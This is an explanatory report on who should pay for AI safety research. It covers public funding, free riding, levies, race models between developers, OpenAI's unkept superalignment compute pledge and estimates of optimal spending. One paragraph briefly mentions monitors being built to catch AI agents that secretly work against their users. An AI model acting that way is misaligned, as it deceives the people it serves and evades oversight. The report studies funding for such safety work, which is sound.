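# Paying for AI safety research: public funding, free riding and levies on developers

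## Who pays for AI safety research, and the economic terms of the dispute

Safety research is meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to find, measure or reduce their dangers, while capability research is meant to make the systems more able. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models of their time, do both. Government institutes, universities and non-profits also do safety research, funded by taxpayers, philanthropists and, in part, the developers themselves.

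People disagree about who should pay for AI safety research because the benefits rarely go only to whoever funded it. A developer that finds a way to make its own model safer may also help its rivals, their customers and people who have never used an AI system. Some conclude that governments should fund the research, others that developers should, and others that ordinary commercial pressure will produce the funding.

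### Who benefits from the research

How far the benefits spread depends on the project. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford project uses one called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, this could let researchers anticipate the result of training and steer it towards safer models. If the method works and the team publishes it, any developer can copy it. The team will also check whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. The same result might therefore make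 models more capable as well as safer, which complicates any attempt to tax or reward safety work separately.

A test of one company's model benefits a much narrower group. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, probes frontier models for weaknesses. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that the technical documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI. OpenAI can fix a weakness found in its model, which benefits its customers. A rival might learn where to look in its own system, but the test did not cover that system.

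Other research addresses risks to the public at large. The AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants fund studies of how AI systems interact with society, including what could go wrong as financial markets, hospitals and energy grids come to depend on them. The institute has selected 20 such projects. The people who stand to gain are patients, bank customers and households on the grid, most of whom had no say in whether anyone installed the AI. A developer has little to sell from such a study and may get only unwelcome findings from it.

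### Who pays now

Frontier developers pay for their own safety teams but mostly do not disclose how much, so outsiders have to estimate. The spending is part of general research budgets, as salaries and computing time, and is hard to separate from product development because a team that makes a model more reliable may serve both the product and the public. In spring 2026 the pseudonymous blogger deathisbad (2026), in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, described an attempt for MATS Research to map every organisation working on AI safety, with its headcount and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. That method can work fairly well for a charity that files accounts, but much less well for a team inside a private company. Outsiders cannot say with confidence whether developers' internal spending is larger or smaller than the sums that follow.

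Governments publish more about their spending. In its research budget plans, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2025), allotted AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, which it says is enough to maintain current operations. DSIT calls the figures a guide, and actual spending may differ. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for AISI but didn't say over what period. This would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million if spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, or to £180 million if spent in a single year. techUK, the trade association for the UK's technology industry, had asked for the increase, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts it as a "welcome win". The request shows that the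 industry values the institute's work, but it also fits the suspicion that firms prefer others to pay for safety research.

AISI passes some of its money on to outside researchers. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds work on making AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control. The programme drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI invited 101 of the applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million total. Other contributors include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charities and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes. The ratio of applications to awards suggests that many researchers are willing to do this work, though it doesn't show how many of the rejected projects deserved money. AISI first promised another round for summer 2026, but now says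 in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it promises other academic grants.

Two smaller AISI programmes work the same way. The Systemic Safety Grants have a fund of £8.5 million. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, £4 million of this went into the first phase, at up to £200,000 a project. The Challenge Fund supports academics and non-profit organisations working on AI security, and is worth £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. AISI asks applicants to this fund for research that would not otherwise happen. Economists call this additionality, and it matters for every scheme in this field because a grant for work that would have been done anyway adds no research.

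The United States government spends far less on its equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. That sum is a ceiling. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the appropriation, in which Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's work on AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million to CAISI. A bill before the House would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the true need is closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because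 nobody yet knew what CAISI would require. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers at a hearing in July 2026 that CAISI could use more money, partly because the experts it needs can easily earn more at private companies. In October the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The budget figures date from before the change.

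Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The gap appears wider in the official figures, at about eight times, since AISI's £60 million is roughly $80 million at the exchange rate of late October 2026. By either estimate, the United States, which has most of the leading developers, gives CAISI a small fraction of what Britain gives AISI.

Philanthropists outspend both institutes. Coefficient Giving, the American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). It committed $351 million in 2025, about three and a half times the combined budgets of AISI and CAISI. It expects the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion, with $352 million committed in August alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These figures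 are the grantmaker's own. They count commitments, some of which it may pay out over several years, and do not separate research from security and fieldbuilding.

The figures for other donors are less certain. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a survey of grantmakers posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Longview, a philanthropic adviser, directed more than $60 million in 2025, based on a statement from a Longview staff member. It estimates the 2026 figure from the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubles that increase to cover twelve months. It also lists planned funding, including $100 million from Macroscopic Ventures and $20–40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Macroscopic figure comes from a job advertisement, which is weaker evidence than a list of grants.

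Developers also jointly fund independent research, on a small scale, through the AI Safety Fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the fund's size as more than $10 million in total since October 2023, part of it from philanthropists, including the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. Coefficient Giving, by comparison, committed more than thirty times that amount in a single month. In the second of the fund's two grant rounds, 11 organisations chosen from over 100 proposals shared more than $5 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors meant to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users.

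Companies sometimes give computing power or access to models instead of money. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory that applies AI to biological threats. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports a five-year pledge by the chipmaker, averaging about $50 million a year, to be delivered through British cloud companies. Such gifts help researchers who would otherwise have to buy computing power or model access, but they do not pay salaries. A credit also probably costs the issuing company less than its face value.

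Adding these sums would not give a reliable total, because they mix planned budgets, multi-year commitments and guesses, and may count some money twice. AISI is one of the Alignment Project's funders, so part of that £27 million may also be in AISI's own budget.

### The economic terms

Economists would call the Stanford training method, once published, close to a public good, which is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that can't easily be withheld from people who don't pay. A street lamp, for example, gives ten people as much light as one, and nobody can switch it off only for the household that refused to contribute. Publication matters because a developer that keeps a safety method secret can stop its rivals from using it.

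Free riding means benefiting from a good that others pay for while contributing less than one's share. A flatmate who uses the washing-up liquid but never buys any is a free rider. The formal argument for public funding starts from the claim that developers are tempted to do the same with safety research.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on other people and that the decision-maker does not count. For example, if a developer releases a model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears a cost that the developer may never have considered.

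A spillover is the part of a research result's value that goes to people other than whoever paid for the research. If a café spends months perfecting a cake and the café across the road copies it within a week, the second café's gain is a spillover. Spillovers are a kind of externality, usually a welcome one. Large spillovers are a reason to fund more research, whoever pays for it, whereas harm to outsiders, which is also an externality, is a reason to charge the firm that causes it, however the money is used.

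A levy is a compulsory charge on a defined group of firms, usually raised for a stated purpose. In some towns, for example, every shop in the centre pays a levy for street cleaning and Christmas lights. Earmarking, also called hypothecation, means reserving the revenue of a tax or levy for one purpose, as when a council may spend its parking charges only on roads. Without earmarking, a government can raise a levy to fund safety research and then spend the revenue on something else.

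A supervisory fee is a charge on regulated firms that pays for their own oversight rather than research. A taxi driver's licence fee, for example, pays for the licensing office to inspect the cab, not to develop safer engines. This distinction is harder to apply to AI because AISI and CAISI each test companies' models and also do research. A charge that paid for the testing would be a supervisory fee, while one that paid for the Stanford project would be a research levy, even if the same office collected both.

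### Three questions that need separate answers

People arguing about how to pay for safety research often conflate three questions: whether the state should fund the research, whether developers should supply the money, and whether a developer's own safety work should reduce the amount it owes.

Existing schemes divide the funding differently among governments, developers and philanthropists. British taxpayers fund AISI, and developers owe nothing. Developers and philanthropists finance the AI Safety Fund without government involvement. A government institute leads the Alignment Project, and OpenAI volunteered about a fifth of its funds. All the company money in these schemes is voluntary, so a developer can stop giving, and no developer faces a charge that it could reduce by doing safety work.

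The answers also depend on different facts. The case for state funding depends on how much of the research's value goes to people who did not pay for it, and on whether officials can pick good projects. Someone convinced of both could still prefer to fund the grants from general taxation, arguing that the whole public benefits. Justifying a charge on developers requires a further argument about who creates the risk and how the charge would affect developers' behaviour. A discount for a developer's own safety work needs its own justification, because someone outside the company would have to measure that work and decide what it was worth.

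Supporters of public funding argue that governments should pay for safety research because it benefits every developer and the public, so each developer has too little reason to fund it. Supporters of a levy want frontier developers to pay for it through a charge on their revenue, their computing power or the chips they use. Supporters of contribution-tied fees would charge a developer less the more safety work it does or funds itself. Opponents of levies reply that customers who want reliable products, courts that award damages and insurers that price risk can make developers pay for safety without a new charge.

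## The case for public funding: developers share the benefits and underfund the work

People who want governments to fund safety research start from the mismatch between who pays for it and who benefits. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report by Blomquist, Siegel and other researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, Tsinghua and elsewhere, argues that markets may provide too little safety because each company or country can benefit from what the others spend. The report does not recommend a particular policy, but it treats this as a reason for more public investment. A government can use taxes to make everyone who benefits contribute.

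### How much research is worth funding

The economist Paul Samuelson published the standard test for spending on public goods in 1954. A sandwich feeds one person, so it is worth making if that person values it at more than it costs. Five developers can all use the same published safety method, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them and to everyone else who benefits. Samuelson's condition is that society should keep funding a public good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals its marginal cost:

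MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Marginal benefit (MB) is what one person or firm gains from the last unit of the good, and marginal cost (MC) is what that unit costs. If another $1 million of research would benefit each of five developers by $300,000, it is worth $1.5 million to them together and should go ahead, but none of them would pay for it alone.

An example with made-up numbers shows how large the shortfall can be. Let G be total spending on safety research, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Each of five developers values the research at 10 ln G, and the public values it at 450 ln G. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra million worth less than the one before, which is plausible if researchers do the most promising projects first. A developer's marginal benefit is 10/G, so when total spending is $20 million, another million is worth only about half a million to each developer.

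A developer acting alone keeps paying as long as 10/G is above 1, that is, until G reaches 10. The five therefore spend $10 million in total rather than $10 million each, because each benefits from what the others have already paid for. The calculation doesn't determine how they split the total. Each developer might put in $2 million, or one might put in all $10 million and the other four nothing.

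If the five developers agreed on a joint budget, their combined marginal benefit would be 50/G, and they would spend $50 million. Adding the public's 450/G gives 500/G, so the best total under Samuelson's condition is $500 million. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, assuming the developers split the whole bill equally.

| Whose benefits count | Total research | Net benefit to each developer | Benefit to the public |
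|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own | 10 | 21 | 1,036 |
| All five developers' | 50 | 29 | 1,760 |
| Everyone's | 500 | −38 | 2,797 |

Free riding keeps the developers' total spending near $10 million instead of $50 million. All five would be better off with the joint budget, but the agreement is hard to keep. Once the other four have paid $10 million each, the fifth gets a benefit of 10 ln 40, about $37 million, if it pays nothing, compared with a net $29 million if it pays its share. Every developer has the same incentive, so without enforcement, total spending falls back towards $10 million.

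The shortfall between $50 million and $500 million has a different cause. Even five developers that trusted each other completely would together spend only $50 million, because the rest of the benefit goes to hospital patients, bank customers and other people outside the agreement. If the developers paid the full $500 million, each would be about $59 million worse off than with no cooperation. An industry fund could therefore stop developers free riding on each other, but its members would have no commercial reason to pay for the benefits to the public.

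Ending the free riding would still do a lot of good in this example. Raising the total from $10 million to $50 million costs $40 million and brings about $805 million in benefits, mostly to the public. Raising it again to $500 million costs another $450 million and brings a further $1.15 billion. The first increase has a slightly larger net gain, about $765 million against $701 million, because the earliest research is the most valuable. Nobody has measured the public's actual benefit, so the example can't be used to determine the right budget.

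Public money can also displace private money. If the government in the example pays for $8 million of research that the developers would otherwise have funded, the developers add only $2 million, and the total is still $10 million. To reach $500 million, the government has to pay for all of it, since no developer contributes once the total has passed $10 million. Real developers may not cut back dollar for dollar, because a company learns things by doing research itself that it would not learn from a published paper.

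### The race to be first

The example counts only the money a developer spends on safety. In a race, the developer also falls behind, because the engineers and chips it puts into safety research are not making its models more capable. Suppose falling behind costs a developer another $1 million for every $1 million of safety research. Developers then stop adding money when 10/G equals 2, and total spending falls from $10 million to $5 million. If all five moved the same effort into safety at once, none would fall behind the others, and the best joint budget would still be $50 million. Racing therefore increases the shortfall in developers' safety spending and makes an agreement between them more valuable.

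Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of such a race, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, several firms compete to build a transformative AI, and each chooses how much safety to build in. Safety slows a firm down, the fastest firm wins, and the risk of disaster depends on how safe the winner's system is. A firm does best if it wins safely, less well if a rival wins safely, and worst if there is a disaster. Each firm can improve its odds of winning by cutting safety, so its rivals have a reason to cut safety too. Averaged over their differing abilities, the firms still have equal chances of winning, so they have given up safety without gaining an advantage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem among AI companies, which all invest less in safety than they would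 like but keep much the same places in the race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors changes the result. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental tasks. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and the industry moves faster and more dangerously.

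The model also has a critical number of firms. Below that number, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above it, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off on average. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that this can be rational because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

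This result complicates the case for giving developers money. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago News reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then pursue both speed and safety. In a crowded market, a developer with a safety grant could spend its own money on speed instead. Grants to universities and non-profits would largely avoid this problem. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see some merit in a cautious, publicly supported AI project, which could encourage private competitors to slow down.

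Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much of developers' haste comes from the wish to win. In the paper's model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. The model covers the period from the arrival of an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives researchers longer to learn how to make each generation of models safe. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, each has a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The earlier a developer reaches the end of the period, the better its chance of winning the prize.

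Gan measures impatience by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer would accept it. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period, and a hurdle of 1 percent means that the delay must lower it by 0.01. The formula for a racing developer's hurdle is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, which gives a hurdle of about 8.3 percent.

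That total has three parts. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percent, because developers would rather have their profits a month sooner. If one rule binds all three developers, this is the only cost of delay, because their odds of winning do not change. The externality adds 0.50 percent. Each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, so it demands a reduction in that hazard three times as large in return for waiting. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 percent.

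Gan then removes the externality and the contest in turn and calculates how the developers would behave.

| Situation | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Racing, but the prize does not depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
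| One rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing developers take 18 months to get through the period, compared with 69 months under the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that separate the two, or 91 percent. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the difference. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates is also much freer to pursue the prize.

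The results of these race models depend on assumptions and are not measurements. Gan assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would produce this result. The 7.5 percent is therefore the part that discounting and the externality left unexplained. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. If the chance is 25 percent, the contest's average share of the difference falls from 65 to 44 percent, and the externality matters more. Below about 11.8 percent, no strength of contest can produce the assumed behaviour. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent, although the questions were not about a race at full speed.

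Gan's common rule is also best only for the developers themselves, like the $50 million joint budget in the earlier example. The model leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefit to customers of getting better AI sooner. It therefore covers developers' failure to cooperate but explains little of the larger shortfall that comes from ignoring the public.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people raced an opponent and could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This is some evidence from outside the models that competition can change behaviour even when people's appetite for risk stays the same. But the players did not run AI companies, so we cannot infer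 from their choices how much any company cuts from its safety budget.

Some executives describe their own position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In the paper's model of two firms, the outcome depends on how quickly each can see what the other is doing. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, both stop once the risk outweighs the profit from going further. If they find out too slowly, each prefers to wait for the other to stop first, and racing until disaster can become self-sustaining.

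Paying for safety research would not remove the incentive to race. Gan tests what happens if each month of safety research produces 25 percent more knowledge, which is roughly what publicly funded research might achieve if all three developers could use it. If the developers did not change their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain, so on these figures the research is still well worth having. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result with two firms whose models become dangerous when they get too far ahead of safety research. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop their models,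 both firms may still race at full speed.

### Voluntary promises

A promise to do more safety work could help if rivals believed it, but they are unlikely to respond to one that outsiders cannot check. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well. Gan is less hopeful. If one of three developers slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the fall in risk is 27 percent of what a rule for all three would bring.

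OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. The company announced a team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, that would have four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over those four years. The promise did not cover later purchases, so even if OpenAI had kept it in full, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the company bought more.

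OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. Kahn's sources were about six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike had given a similar account publicly when he resigned, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". In 2026 the newsletter Tech Brew cited a New Yorker report that put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

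The wording of the pledge made it hard to say when OpenAI had broken it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the final year. Under the last schedule, getting so little in the first year would not have broken the pledge. Shutting down the team made it clear that OpenAI would not keep the pledge, but outsiders could have seen the shortfall much earlier if the pledge had defined the quantity and set a date for each part.

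The episode shows that a developer can drop a voluntary commitment without a formal penalty. It is weaker evidence that free riding was the reason. Kahn's sources also blamed internal politics. Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and they said that once he stopped working at the company, the team had no one senior enough to argue for its share of the chips, though one source said the shortages had started before then. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. A company that sincerely held that view could make the same cuts as one that hoped to rely on its rivals' research.

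Developers do give away some of their safety research. In December 2023, the superalignment team, which has since closed, published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, and any competitor could read it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited list of research questions from 2016, had authors at Google and OpenAI. Blomquist and colleagues note that freely available papers and open-source tools have long been the norm in AI safety research. These examples are consistent with the argument for public funding, which is that developers fund some shared research but stop too soon. In the earlier example, five developers acting alone still spend $10 million on research that everyone can use. The argument would be weaker if developers' open research kept growing to match its value to the public, but their spending is too poorly documented for anyone to check.

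A more recent voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties, and none of these measures commits a company to pay for research that other companies could use. The accord may make each signatory's own models safer, but it does little about the shortage of shared research.

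### Governments that rely on each other

Taxation stops people within a country from free riding, but countries can still free ride on each other. A safety method that a British institute publishes also protects people in France and Brazil, whose governments may then see less need to fund safety research themselves. Blomquist and colleagues compare AI safety with a stable climate and the eradication of disease, which benefit every country whether or not it helped pay for them.

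In the earlier example, suppose the public's benefit of 450 ln G is split equally among ten countries, so that each government values the research at 45 ln G. If each government acts alone, none will add funding once the total reaches $45 million. That is slightly less than the five developers could have funded by cooperating, and less than a tenth of the best total.

The result changes if one country has much more at stake than the others. A country that valued the research at 200 ln G would fund $200 million by itself, and the other governments would then prefer to contribute nothing. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for members with enough resources and interest to provide a public good regardless of what others do, and they suggest that powerful states may be in this position with AI safety. A single large state could therefore fund a good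 deal of research out of self-interest, though in the example it would spend well under $500 million.

Current spending does not fit this picture neatly, because the United States, which might be expected to pay as the largest economy, spends far less on CAISI than Britain does on AISI. It may rely on other countries, value the research less, or prefer to fund related work through other agencies. Canadian and Australian funding for the Alignment Project suggests that governments can pool some money without a treaty.

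Rivalry between states makes cooperation harder, because a government that wants to lead in AI has the same reason as a developer to put speed first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if states came to see superintelligence as an enormous prize for whoever reached it first, they would take time and resources away from safety research. The United States and China would also find it much harder to work together on the research that both needed. Blomquist and colleagues add that countries may withhold safety tools to keep a technological lead, even where sharing them would make everybody safer.

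But governments have reasons to start without waiting for a global agreement. Blomquist and colleagues point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety all developed nationally or regionally before there were international standards. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, led first to improvements within the United States. Many AI risks are also local to begin with. If a government pays for a study of how AI could fail in its own hospitals or power grid, its own citizens get much of the benefit, so it is less tempted to wait for another country to pay. Blomquist and colleagues also caution that treating AI safety as a shared responsibility should not make the leading developers and states less accountable. Taxpayers may have good reason to fund the research while developers remain responsible for testing their own products.

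### Secret results and research that pays for itself

The free-riding argument applies only to research that others can use. Economists would call a secret safety method a club good, because many could use it at once but its owner can exclude outsiders. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples of club goods.

Secrecy prevents free riding but creates waste. If each of the five developers in the example kept its results to itself, each would spend $10 million on research. Total spending would be $50 million, the same as under the joint budget, but each developer would have only $10 million worth of knowledge, and some or all of them might have paid to discover the same thing. Industry spending figures, even if published, would therefore be a poor measure of how much usable safety knowledge the money had bought. A government that paid for research and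 let the recipient keep the results to itself would get the same poor value, so the case for public funding also supports requiring recipients to share their findings.

Sharing has limits, because some safety findings could help people build more capable or more dangerous systems. Blomquist and colleagues call this the entanglement of safety and capabilities, and note that the benefits of sharing safety advances have to be weighed against the risks of spreading military or other sensitive capabilities. A government might sensibly fund such work and share it only with developers that could protect it. Other developers and researchers would then learn nothing from it. The public could still benefit, though, since a hospital is safer if the developer of its AI has fixed a dangerous fault, even if no one else knows how. Secrecy prevents free riding among developers, but there is still reason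 to count the benefits to people who are not the developer's customers.

Other safety research pays for itself, because customers want reliable products and companies want to avoid damages claims. A developer that stops its model from inventing legal cases can sell it to more law firms, so the developer will probably fund that work without a grant. Public money spent there would mostly replace the developer's own. Grants are much easier to justify for research that no single developer could sell, such as a study of how AI systems might fail together in financial markets.

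Philanthropists can also step in, as well as governments, and they already pay for research whose benefits they cannot sell. In the example, every dollar that a donor gives towards the $500 million is one less for taxpayers to provide. But research that takes a decade needs funding that lasts as long, and a donor can change its priorities as freely as OpenAI changed its plans for the superalignment team.

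## How much a society should spend on reducing AI risk

Setting a budget with Samuelson's condition requires an estimate of what the public would gain from the spending. Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) attempts this for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He models existential risk as a one-time chance that AI kills everyone, and asks what share of national income (GDP) would be worth spending to lower it. In most of the cases he considers, the answer is at least 1 percent a year for about a decade. Gilson (2026), in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article, puts this at more than $310 billion a year. That is hundreds of times what the largest known funder of safety work expects to commit in 2026.

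### Covid and the value of a life

Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid the virus. Many AI researchers think AI is at least as dangerous, and their median estimates of the risk in surveys are 5 to 10 percent. If avoiding a 0.3 percent risk was worth nearly 4 percent of GDP, it might be worth spending a similar amount to reduce AI risk.

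He puts little weight on the comparison and concedes that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount for Covid. In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of the paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) adds that people who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves. Spending on AI risk protects everyone, including people and countries that pay nothing, so the Covid figure may overstate what anyone would pay.

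The main argument starts from the roughly $10 million value that American agencies put on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger falls sometime in the next 20 years, the country could spread the payments over that period, at about 5 percent of GDP a year. These figures assume that the spending would remove the whole risk, but it might remove only a little of it.

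### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

Jones therefore adds a term for how much the spending achieves. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would do if people spent it on themselves. This gives the condition:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The responsiveness of risk to spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

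For a lower bound, he uses guesses he considers cautious. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000, so v is 180. He sets the risk at 1 percent and η at 0.01, so 1 percent more spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent, and he concludes that it could be optimal to spend at least that share of GDP.

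In the full model, η changes with the amount spent, because money does less good as the easier part of the risk disappears. The baseline is a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. With these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. The table shows how the result changes when Jones varies one input at a time.

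| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
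| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Future people count as much as a second population of today's size | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can reduce the best budget because less money is then needed, as in the row where spending a year's GDP removes 80 percent of the avoidable risk. If the risk is low enough or spending is ineffective enough, the best budget drops quite suddenly to zero. Jones calculates that this happens if the initial risk is 0.1 percent, or if money is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

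Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so 65.1 percent is not the probability that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

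Jones's percentages look too high even on his own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The mismatch seems to arise because spending in the full model lasts for a ten-year period, but Jones measures the value of a life, v, in single years of consumption. Measured in ten-year periods, v is about 18 instead of 180, which has the same effect on the answer as making the risk ten times smaller. The baseline answer then becomes zero, and many more of the simulations would also give zero. Spending 8.3 percent of GDP would be right for an initial risk of 5 percent, not 0.5 percent. Some AI researchers put the risk that high, although the survey questions were not about the next ten years.

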